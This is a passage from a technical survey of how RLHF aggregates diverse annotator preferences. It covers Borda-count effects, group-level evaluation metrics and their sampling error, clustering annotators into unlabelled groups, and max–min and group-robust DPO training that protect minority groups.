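With more than two responses, Borda count can favour one that hardly anyone likes best. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
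| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. Two of the three annotator types prefer it to a short summary, and two prefer it to a long one. The margin depends heavily on the noise in the labels. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative under the Bradley–Terry model, but 67% with hard labels. The effect will therefore look stronger in an experiment that uses fixed rules than in one with noisy annotators.

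Borda counts also depend on which alternatives are in the data. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user, one preferring response 1 and the other response 2. A third response is neither type's favourite. Raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves response 1 ahead of response 2, even with unlimited data and no change in any response's average reward.

They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. When all options were sampled equally often, the Borda winner was "not too likely", which was only the second or third choice of each group. The option with the highest average reward was "not at all likely",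 the Republicans' first choice. A moderate change in how often the options were sampled (a total variation distance of 0.2) changed the Borda winner.

This is an odd test of a voting rule because respondents were describing their own plans and didn't need to agree on one answer. The researchers also picked the question because it showed the effect. Of the 1,519 questions they examined from 19 Pew surveys, different sampling could change the Borda ranking on 306 and the top option on 136. On most questions, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, perhaps because the political groups often answered alike.

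In the film-review task, a review's $S$ and $C$ are its ranks among the continuations generated by GPT-2, the starting model. A different sampling temperature or length limit can therefore change the pooled ranking even if the groups' rules and shares stay the same. Researchers who compare two minority shares should draw both sets of pairs from the same pool of continuations.

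## Measuring what each group gets

The reward model may rank a small group's preference pairs wrongly, and the policy may write responses the group dislikes. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures the reward model, while gold scores and win rates measure the policy's responses.

### Reward-model accuracy

A group's accuracy is the fraction of its held-out pairs on which the reward model gives the group's preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Chakraborty and colleagues measured it for a single reward model trained on their simulated elementary-school and PhD groups, varying the ratio of users between the two.

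| Ratio of users | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean | Mean weighted by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The plain mean appears in their paper as the "total". The last column does not appear there. It is a recalculation from their figures that counts each group in proportion to its users. At 10:1, for example, it is

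$$\frac{10 \times 0.716 + 1 \times 0.420}{11} = 0.689.$$

Accuracy on a test set with the same mix as the training data would therefore be 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1, even though the minority's accuracy fell by 28 points.

*PAFO* has a case where the overall figure does hide a loss. It simulates 500 users who each prefer one of five writing styles. Two styles are common, preferred by 60% and 25% of users, and three are rare, preferred by 5% each. A single reward model was right on 71.67% of all pairs, but its accuracy was 78.76% for users who prefer the common styles and only 31.47% for those who prefer the rare ones. Each pair sets the user's preferred style against one of the other four at random, so a model that ranked styles only by popularity would be right about 25% of the time for users who prefer the rare ones. By that standard, the reward model almost completely neglected these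 users' preferences.

The plain mean also helps diagnose why results change. If both groups judge the same test pairs and a model switches sides on a disputed pair, one group gains what the other loses, so the mean stays the same. In the idealized film-review task, it is 75% at every minority share. In the table above, it falls from 0.686 to 0.568, so siding with the majority can't be the whole explanation. The model may have become worse in general because it had less training data. Each group had only 30 training users, so a 10:1 mixture has at most 33 users, compared with 60 at 1:1. The two groups' test pairs may also have differed.

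Accuracy gives a near tie the same weight as a glaring difference, and it is weak evidence of how a reward model will score text unlike the test pairs. Gopinadh and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not train a policy, so their results show what a reward model learned but not what users would have received.

### Mean gold score

To grade a policy, researchers have it respond to held-out prompts and average each group's gold score over the responses. For group $u$ with gold score $g_u$, the result is

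$$G_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[g_u(x,y)\big].$$

These averages are hard to compare between groups because each group has its own scoring rule. In the mathematics task of *SharedRep-RLHF*, the majority mostly wants short answers and the minority mostly wants step-by-step Socratic explanations. The researchers trained one policy directly on the gold scores, always optimizing for whichever group scored lower. It averaged 0.784 for the majority and 0.415 for the minority. This policy didn't learn from preference data, so scarce preference data can't explain the difference. The Socratic scoring rule may give lower scores in general, or the small model may be bad at writing Socratic explanations.

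A fairer comparison measures how much of the possible improvement each group received. Let $\pi_u$ be a policy trained for group $u$ alone, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. Then

$$h_u(\pi) = \frac{G_u(\pi) - G_u(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{G_u(\pi_u) - G_u(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

is 0 if the group is no better off than before training and 1 if it does as well as with a policy of its own. Adding a constant to a group's gold score, or changing its units, has no effect on $h_u$. For example, suppose the sentiment group's score goes from 0.50 to 0.90 and its own policy would reach 0.95, while the brevity group's score goes from 0.40 to 0.50 and its own policy would reach 0.90. The sentiment group got 89% of its possible gain and the brevity group got 20%.

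Researchers should also report each policy's KL divergence from the starting model. One method may score higher than another method for both groups only because its policy moved further from that model.

### The gap between groups

Many papers measure fairness by the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) similarly calls a reward model fair if it performs about equally well for every group.

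The gap between two groups' scores can shrink because both groups are worse off. In the mathematics task, the policy trained on the true scores left a gap of 0.369, with the majority at 0.784 and the minority at 0.415. When the researchers used learned reward models instead, with a 1% minority share, the gap was 0.166, but the majority's score was down to 0.405 and the minority's to 0.239. A paper that reports the gap should therefore also report the lowest group's score.

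Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, focus on the worst-off group, reporting the highest loss of any group and the largest "reward error", the true reward a group forgoes when it gets the policy's top-ranked response instead of its own favourite. For a model trained on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, they also show all five groups' losses and the gap between the best and the worst. If they numbered the countries in that order, the worst-off groups were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data.

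Dividing the gap by the average score to compare models whose scores have different scales can give meaningless results, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight public reward models score 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. They divided the largest difference between fields by the overall mean and got values from −111.52% to 262.89%. If two fields average 1 and 2, this calculation gives 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers the result to 9% without changing any ranking.

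The highest-ranked reward model in the study was among the fairest by this measure, at 12.49%. But its F-statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, was the second highest of the eight models. That statistic doesn't depend on where zero falls on the score scale, and its value implies that the field explains about 16% of the variation in this model's scores, compared with 3% for the model with the lowest F-statistic. However, the abstracts answer different prompts, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, so differences between fields may be weak evidence about fairness.

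When users don't fall into clear groups, researchers can relate accuracy for each user to how widely other users share that user's preferences. *PAFO* fits a line to these two quantities for 100 simulated users. With a single reward model, the slope was 0.77, so accuracy was about 8 points higher for a user whose choices had 10 points more support from other users.

### Win rates

A win rate is the fraction of prompts on which a policy's response beats the response of a fixed opponent, so its meaning depends on the opponent. Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, the model they started from, as the opponent and GPT-4 as the judge. A group with a win rate below 50% there would have been better off without the preference training. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses the policy trained on the true gold scores as the opponent, and compares gold scores instead of using a judge. Even a good policy should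 usually lose to that opponent, so a win rate of 30% may be respectable.

Here are the win rates that Chakraborty and colleagues report for policies trained on a single reward model:

| Preferences (majority / minority) | Majority at 1:1 | Majority at 10:1 | Minority at 1:1 | Minority at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 56.00% | 55.11% | 51.97% | 45.08% |
| Concise / informative | 53.73% | 53.96% | 54.00% | 45.98% |
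| Friendly / unfriendly | 55.85% | 56.00% | 52.62% | 45.00% |

Win rates ignore the size of each win or loss, so they can disagree with mean scores. For example, if the opponent scores 0.80 on each of four prompts, a policy that scores 0.79 every time never wins, while one that scores 0.90 once and 0.10 three times wins 25% of the time, even though its mean score is only 0.30. Win rates and mean scores disagreed in *SharedRep-RLHF*'s film-review task with a 1% minority share. One method gave the majority a mean score of 0.693 and another gave it 0.445, but the lower-scoring method had the higher win rate, at 26.67% compared with 21.31%.

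### Sampling error

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Chakraborty and colleagues used 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Some of their figures can't come from exactly 50 decisions (48.89%, for example, is 22 out of 45), but the error must be about this size. A minority win rate of 45% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 50%. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent, which is larger than the minority losses of 7 to 8 points in the table. However, all three minorities lost a similar amount, which is some evidence of a real effect. Reducing the standard error of a single win rate to 2 points would take 625 prompts.

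The paper has strong evidence that pooling harmed the reward model's accuracy for the minority, and much weaker evidence that the trained policies served the minority worse. All the group accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which fits 250 test pairs per group and would give a standard error of about 3 points. The minority's fall from 0.704 to 0.420 is nearly seven times the standard error of the difference. The majority's rise from 0.668 to 0.716 is only slightly more than one standard error, so it may be chance. Most of the minority's loss had already appeared at 2:1, and the further fall to 0.420 could also be chance.

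Using the same prompts for both policies makes a comparison more precise, because easy and hard prompts affect both. Suppose policy A beats the opponent on 28 of 50 prompts and policy B on 24. If their outcomes differ on only 10 prompts, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 6 points instead of 10.

Chance also creates gaps between groups. Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of their 60 raters, which leaves roughly 80 test pairs for each of three groups and a standard error of about 5.5 points in each group's accuracy. If the three groups had the same true accuracy, the best and worst would still differ by about 9 points on average. The reported gap for the pooled model was 15.9 points, which would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap with separate reward models was 9.6 points, about what chance alone would produce. The pooled model's overall accuracy was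 46.9%, no better than guessing, so it may have learned little about anybody's preferences.

Measures of inequality between individual users have the same problem. The 100 users in *PAFO* have 20 test pairs each. For a single reward model, the standard deviation of accuracy across users was 19% of the mean. Even if the true accuracy were the same for every user, that figure would be about 10%.

### Variation between training runs

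Testing on more prompts measures one trained policy's win rate more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained the same way with a different random seed would get a similar result. Suppose the true win rates of such policies have a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one policy on 1,000 prompts then estimates the method's average win rate with a standard error of about 5.2 points. Using 10,000 prompts only lowers the error to about 5.0, while training five policies and testing each on a separate set of 1,000 prompts lowers it to about 2.3.

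The mathematics results in *SharedRep-RLHF* suggest that this variation can be large. When the researchers trained for the worst-off group with separate reward models, the minority scored 0.239 with a 1% share of the data and 0.137 with a 5% share. Five times as much data should not have made the minority worse off, so differences between training runs probably played a part. The paper reports an error of at most 0.003 for these scores without explaining what it covers, but it is so small that it probably reflects only variation among the test responses.

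Ramesh and colleagues report the most runs, with 20 seeds for simulations that use 300 preference pairs and five for the language model trained on survey answers. Chakraborty and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor error bars. Gopinadh and colleagues give one seed for sorting raters into groups and report no repeated runs.

A new seed should redraw the preference data as well as the random numbers used in training. A 1% minority may have only 100 pairs, and which 100 it gets could affect its results more than anything that happens during training.

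### Circular grading

Grading is circular when the judge is likely to share the labeller's mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly rates any long answer as suited to a PhD student. A policy trained on its labels learns to write long answers, and if GPT-4 also judges the results, it counts those answers as wins. The group then seems well served, even if real PhD students would disagree.

In the larger experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates. Jang and colleagues had also used GPT-4 for both, and human judges favoured a different training method than GPT-4 did.

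Using the same scoring rule to simulate a group's choices and to evaluate the result is less of a problem, because the rule defines the group's true preference. But the score can't show whether real people who like positive reviews would like the result.

Using a judge from another developer helps, but two language models may share a misconception. Some preferences can be checked directly. A word count shows whether the group that wants concise answers is getting shorter ones, and a readability formula gives a rough idea of whether a child could follow an explanation. For the rest, people could judge a sample of comparisons. With 200 of them, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

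### Responses that exploit the gold score

An independent judge can reveal a bad labeller, but sometimes an absurd output satisfies the preference itself best. For a group that values only brevity, the ideal review is empty. In the film-review task of Chakraborty and colleagues, "Loved it" would satisfy both groups, whatever the film. Gao and colleagues could detect a policy exploiting a learned reward model because the policy's gold score fell. That check fails when a policy exploits the gold score itself, because every score in the experiment goes up.

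Readers can't tell from the mean score alone how short the responses are. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, the film-review policy trained on the true gold scores has a mean conciseness of 0.848. Its reviews average 15 characters if conciseness is one minus the length divided by 100 characters, but 152 if the divisor is 1,000. Papers should therefore report the distribution of lengths and print some randomly chosen responses.

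Exploitation also distorts the scaled score $h_u$. If the brevity group's own policy writes almost nothing, any readable review looks like a failure to serve that group. One solution is to stop rewarding brevity below a sensible length, such as 40 characters with $c = 1 - \max(\text{length}, 40)/100$.

### Controls

Four additions would make most of these experiments easier to interpret:

- A policy trained for each group alone shows how well that group could have done. *PAFO* includes a similar control for reward models. Further training on minority users alone raised a personalized model's accuracy on the rare styles from 69.67% to 82.73%, so those preferences were learnable. It also cut accuracy on the common styles from 78.40% to 49.41%.
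- A balanced mixture with the same total number of pairs shows whether scarcity caused the loss. If a group does just as badly with half of the data, its preference may be hard to learn or hard to combine with the other group's.
- A policy trained directly on the gold scores shows what the training algorithm can achieve without reward-model errors. If the minority does badly even then, collecting more of its preferences won't be enough.
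- Several seeds for every condition, including the controls, show whether a difference between two methods is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

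## Finding groups that are not labelled

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which group each annotator belongs to, but real preference data rarely include that information. Some datasets record which pairs the same person judged, and others record nothing about the annotators. Researchers therefore hide the group labels from an algorithm and check whether it can recover them from the annotators' choices.

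### Sorting annotators by their choices

Chakraborty and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and fitting models to the guesses. The researchers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the assignments settle:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that annotator's choices.
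2. Refit each reward model on the pairs from its own annotators.

The best model for annotator $h$ is the one with the highest log-likelihood,

$$\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\, \in\, \mathcal{D}_h} \log \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of pairs that $h$ labelled and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

Suppose three annotators each judge ten pairs in which one review is shorter and the other more positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, each reward model is a single number, the probability of choosing the shorter review. Model 1 starts at 0.9 and model 2 at 0.7. The table gives the log-likelihood of each annotator's choices under each model, with the higher value in bold.

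| Annotator | Chose the shorter review | Round 1, model 1 (0.9) | Round 1, model 2 (0.7) | Round 2, model 1 (0.9) | Round 2, model 2 (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 times | **−3.25** | −4.41 | **−3.25** | −7.78 |
| Ben | 8 times | −5.45 | **−5.26** | **−5.45** | −7.58 |
| Cleo | 1 time | −20.83 | **−11.19** | −20.83 | **−6.18** |

In round 1, Ana goes to model 1, while Ben and Cleo go to model 2. Refitting leaves model 1 at 0.9 and moves model 2 to 0.45, because Ben and Cleo chose the shorter review 9 times out of 20. Model 2 now predicts Ben badly, so he moves to model 1 in round 2. Refitting then moves the models to 0.85 and 0.1, and a third round changes nothing.

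Another EM method, common in crowdsourcing, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how reliable each worker is. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that this method can settle on the majority's opinion, because members of the majority agree with one another. It then treats workers in a consistent minority as careless.

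Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on 60 simulated users from two equal groups, and it had assigned every user correctly after four iterations. The task was easy because the groups had opposite preferences and each user's choices were consistent, apart from occasional errors. If the models are already right, and each annotator's choice has an average probability of 70% under their own group's model and 30% under the other's, the algorithm misassigns 30% of annotators who have made one choice, 8% of those who have made 11, and 2% of those who have made 25. If the groups disagreed on only a tenth of the pairs, an annotator would have to compare about 250 pairs to make 25 informative choices.

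The researchers also gave the algorithm the correct number of groups, two, and no user fell between them. Because the groups were the same size, the result doesn't show whether EM can find a small one.

### Sorting annotators by the text they chose

Gopinadh and colleagues instead group raters by what their chosen answers have in common. They convert the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, average them for each rater, and append a number for length. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, then sorts the 60 raters into three clusters, and each cluster gets its own reward model. The data contain 971 pairs, about 16 per rater.

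The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 (1 is a perfect match, and random grouping averages 0). Even so, separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. If raters follow their assigned preferences 80 to 85% of the time, even a perfect model would reach only about 83%, although the paper calls its setting "noise-free".

The choice of features may explain many of the clustering errors. The three groups prefer answers of 20–35, 40–60 and 60–90 words, so length alone should separate them fairly well. But length is only one of 385 features. The researchers scaled all of them to the same variance, and k-means gives each the same weight, so the other 384 can easily outweigh length.

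The result also provides no evidence about scarce groups, because the true groups are equal in size. Accuracy rose by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two "minorities" and by 7.3 points for the "majority". If those names refer to the sizes of the clusters, the clustering created any difference in size.

The paper also doesn't explain which choices it used to place each held-out rater in a cluster, which the method must do before it can pick a reward model. If it used the same choices to test the model, the accuracy will be too high.

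### Giving an annotator partial membership

Hard assignment treats Ben's near tie in round 1 the same way as Cleo's clear preference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, let annotators belong partly to each group. If $L_u(h)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives to all of annotator $h$'s choices, and $\eta_u$ is the current estimate of the group's share of annotators, the annotator's weight in group $u$ is

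$$\gamma_{h,u} = \frac{\eta_u\, L_u(h)}{\sum_v \eta_v\, L_v(h)}.$$

If the groups start with equal shares, Ben would count 45% toward model 1 and 55% toward model 2 in the first round. The method, EM-DPO, then trains one policy per group on every annotator's pairs, weighted in this way, and re-estimates the shares.

The researchers tested EM-DPO on simulated users who answered survey questions according to the answers recorded in four countries. The training set had 1,500 users with 32 questions each.

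| Country | Share of users | One policy for everyone | EM-DPO | Separate policies with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

Accuracy rose for Britain, the smallest group, but fell for Indonesia and Mexico. Even the true labels helped little, so these countries' answers may be too similar for separate policies to matter much. The comparison also favours EM-DPO because the researchers report, for each country, whichever of the four policies does best on that country's evaluation data, while a single policy gives them only one result to report. EM-DPO produced larger score margins between preferred and rejected answers, but a policy can increase its margins without ranking more pairs correctly.

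Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point. They initialize it with k-means clustering and suggest that annotators' demographics might work better.

### Describing each user with a vector

People may differ by degrees instead of falling into groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of groups with a short vector $z$ for each user. An encoder network takes a few of the user's labelled comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model then scores a response using the text and $z$. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalizes distributions of $z$ that are far from a standard one. Users with similar preferences should get similar vectors, and researchers don't have to choose the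 number of groups.

In one test, some simulated users valued helpfulness and the others valued honesty. Variational preference learning predicted 74.75% of their choices, compared with 49.84% for a single reward model. The researchers had removed the pairs on which both kinds of user agreed, so a single model could predict only about half of the choices if the two kinds were equally common. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. The method still outperformed a single model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers that described each user.

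Poddar and colleagues note that their users were synthetic and that each new user had to answer questions from a fixed set. Gopinadh and colleagues later objected that such methods adapt to users without addressing how the training objective favours some preferences over others. The objection has some force because the encoder and reward model are fitted to an average over all users, so a rare preference has little influence on what they learn. The personalized reward model in *PAFO* was similarly less accurate for rare writing styles than for common ones. But a reward model that takes $z$ as input can give two users opposite rankings, so it doesn't have to favour the majority when they disagree.

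### What anonymous choices leave open

These methods need a record of which choices came from the same person. Without names, the choices of Ana, Ben and Cleo are just 18 votes for shorter reviews and 12 for more positive ones, which could equally have come from three people with mild preferences.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50:50 on a pair:

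| Population | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Annotators who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the responses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking each annotator the same question twice reveals the two groups with firm preferences, and offering a "no preference" option reveals the people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's two answers are independent given their underlying preference. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

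Shirali and colleagues, who proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average reward, show how a second comparison from the same annotator helps. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, 52% of the pooled labels favoured A, just as they would if all annotators were identical and nearly indifferent. But if everyone answers twice, 34% of the mixed population choose A both times, compared with 27% of the identical annotators. The difference between the first figure and the square of the overall rate measures how much choice probabilities vary between people:

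$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = P(\text{A both times}) - P(\text{A})^2.$$

In practice, the two comparisons can concern different prompts, because Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict one person's answers to any two comparisons together. From this they estimate $V$, the variance between annotators in the reward difference between two responses. Ordinary DPO assumes that the pooled probability of choosing A is $\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the difference between the scores that the policy implies. Their correction replaces this with

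$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

In a small simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate and can overshoot. When 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, the average score difference is 1.32. Ordinary DPO gives 1.05, and the correction gives 1.90 even if $V$ is known exactly.

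A different remedy is to offer three responses instead of two. Suppose half of the annotators score responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair then splits 50:50, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. When annotators pick their favourite of all three, A and C each get 44% of the choices and B gets 12%, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited annotators, varied responses, and rewards that are linear in known features. Having each person compare many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

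Their experiment with limited data, in which each simulated user made one choice, shows a smaller benefit. For two exactly opposed personalities, EM-DPO's accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs, and 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Policies trained with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

The impossibility results mean that no method works for every population, but some populations can be recovered from anonymous comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is "generically" identifiable if the data include comparisons of every pair among at least five items. "Generically" allows for rare exceptions, such as two equal-sized groups with exactly opposed preferences, which simulations often use. Preference datasets also often have only two responses per prompt, so a method must assume that preferences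 carry over between prompts. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model of two annotators recovered the overall distribution of preferences without annotator identities, but the researchers had given it the correct number of annotators and form of their behaviour.

### When the number of groups is wrong

EM fits the models to predict all the choices as well as possible, so large groups have more influence on how it divides the annotators. Suppose half of the majority choose the shorter review 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, while a minority chooses it 10% of the time. Three models can fit all three groups. With two models and enough choices per annotator, the best fit isolates the minority only if its share is above about 12%. Below that, splitting the majority gives a better fit. With a 5% share, the minority is grouped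 with the half of the majority that chooses the shorter review 60% of the time. That cluster chooses the shorter review 55% of the time overall, so the reward model used for the minority still scores the shorter review higher.

Using too many models splits real groups and leaves each model with less data. A good average fit also doesn't guarantee that every group has a model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that the reward functions of $k$ randomly chosen annotators reproduce the population's choice rates with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$. For ten annotators the bound is 0.025, but a random ten will include someone from a 1% minority less than 10% of the time.

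### When the minority has few annotators

Even with the right number of groups and accurate models, sorting errors can leave a small group outnumbered in its own cluster. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators belong to the minority, the two groups have opposite preferences, and each annotator makes 25 choices that follow their group's preference 70% of the time. Hard assignment misplaces just under 2% of annotators, which puts about 17 members of the majority in the minority's cluster, more than the minority's 10 members.

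Partial membership reduces this problem because it takes the groups' shares into account. When the minority's share is 1%, an annotator needs at least six more minority-like choices than majority-like ones to count mostly as a member of the minority. Almost no majority annotators would reach that threshold by chance, but about two of the ten real members would miss it. Collecting more choices from each annotator reduces both kinds of error. Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions gives the minority's model more data, but it adds misplaced annotators at the same rate as real members.

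## Training for the worst-off group

Even with a good reward model for every group, a developer who wants one policy for everybody must decide how to combine them. Averaging the rewards by group size favours the majority again. Chakraborty and colleagues instead borrow an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It judges an outcome by how well the worst-off fare. For groups, this gives the max–min objective:

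$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big\}.$$

### The max–min loop

The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Have the current policy answer a batch of prompts.
2. Score the answers with each group's reward model, and average the scores for each group.
3. Pick the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, keeping the usual KL penalty.

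If the sentiment group averages 0.5 and the brevity group 0.4, the next update rewards short reviews. Once the brevity group's average passes the sentiment group's, updates reward positive reviews instead.

This objective does not weight groups by their share of the data. While a group with 1% of the data is the worst off, every update optimizes for that group. Its size matters only because a reward model fitted to few preference pairs may be inaccurate.

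The best max–min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_u \alpha_u\, r_u(x,y)\Big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_u$ add up to one and only groups tied for last place can have a positive weight. With two groups, either they finish level and share the weight, or one stays behind and gets all of it. If one group scores response A at 1.1 and B at −1.1, and the other group scores them the opposite way, each gets a weight of one half. A starting model that was equally likely to write A or B then stays as it was, whatever the groups' sizes.

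When one group gets all the weight, the other group's preferences have no effect on the policy. Max–min training can therefore neglect a majority as completely as single-reward RLHF can neglect a minority. In the mathematics task of *SharedRep-RLHF*, the minority stayed far behind even after max–min training on the gold scores, so most of the updates were probably based on that group's scores.

### Results with GPT-2 and Tulu2

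On the film-review task with an 80/20 split, Chakraborty and colleagues' max–min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short, while their single-reward policy did not. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give exact values. The results show that max–min training can find a response that suits both groups when one exists, as it does in this task.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's.

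| Simulated group | Max–min | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary level (majority) | 57.50% | 56.00% | 55.11% |
| PhD level (minority) | 60.00% | 51.97% | 45.08% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.50% | 53.73% | 53.96% |
| Informative (minority) | 56.00% | 54.00% | 45.98% |
| Friendly (majority) | 57.78% | 55.85% | 56.00% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.56% | 52.62% | 45.00% |

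For the unfriendly group, max–min training beats the 10:1 model by 10.6 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. But all three minorities did better by a similar or larger amount, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

The 10:1 policy also differs from the max–min policy in both its objective and its data. The paper gives one max–min result for each pair of groups and describes fitting the max–min reward models to 60 users split evenly between the two, so the 10:1 policy had far less minority data. The 1:1 policy is a fairer comparison. Relative to that policy, the minorities gained 2 to 8 points and the majorities 1 to 2. The experiment does not show how max–min training works when the minority is scarce.

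The win rates also suggest that the groups conflicted less than their descriptions imply. If two groups always disagreed about which answer was better, their win rates would total 100%. Under max–min training, the elementary and PhD groups' rates total 117.5%, so, ignoring ties, both must have preferred the new answer on at least 17.5% of prompts. An answer can't be both simpler and more specialized than the original, so some of the improvement probably came from qualities that both groups valued, such as accuracy or clarity.

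### Weighting groups in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to supply group averages, so Ramesh and colleagues compare the groups' losses instead. Let $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ be the DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs. Their method, group-robust DPO (GR-DPO), minimizes the largest of these losses, which is the same as minimizing a weighted sum whose weights an opponent chooses to make it as large as possible:

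$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Moving all the weight to the worst group at every step would make training unstable, so the algorithm shifts it gradually. In simplified form, each update is

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_h \alpha_h\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_h}},$$

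where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no change in the losses, the worse-off group's weight rises to 55% after one update, 73% after five and 88% after ten. The policy takes a gradient step after each update, with each group's pairs counting in proportion to its weight.

The actual algorithm draws one pair at a time, picking groups in proportion to their size. To compensate, it multiplies the loss by $N/N_g$, the total number of pairs divided by the number in that group. A 1% group appears in about one step in 100, with its loss multiplied by 100, which makes training noisier. In the convergence proof, which covers policies in which only the final layer is trained, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. Training therefore needs 20 times as many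 steps when the smallest group is 1% of the data as when it is 20%.

A group can have a high loss because its choices are inconsistent, even if the policy doesn't neglect it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 for a group that picks its favourite response 55% of the time and 0.20 for one that picks it 95% of the time. GR-DPO would keep moving weight to the less consistent group even after its loss reached the minimum, when further training couldn't lower it. An experimenter who simulates the annotators can calculate each group's minimum loss and subtract it, but someone with real labels would have to estimate it.

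### Tests of GR-DPO

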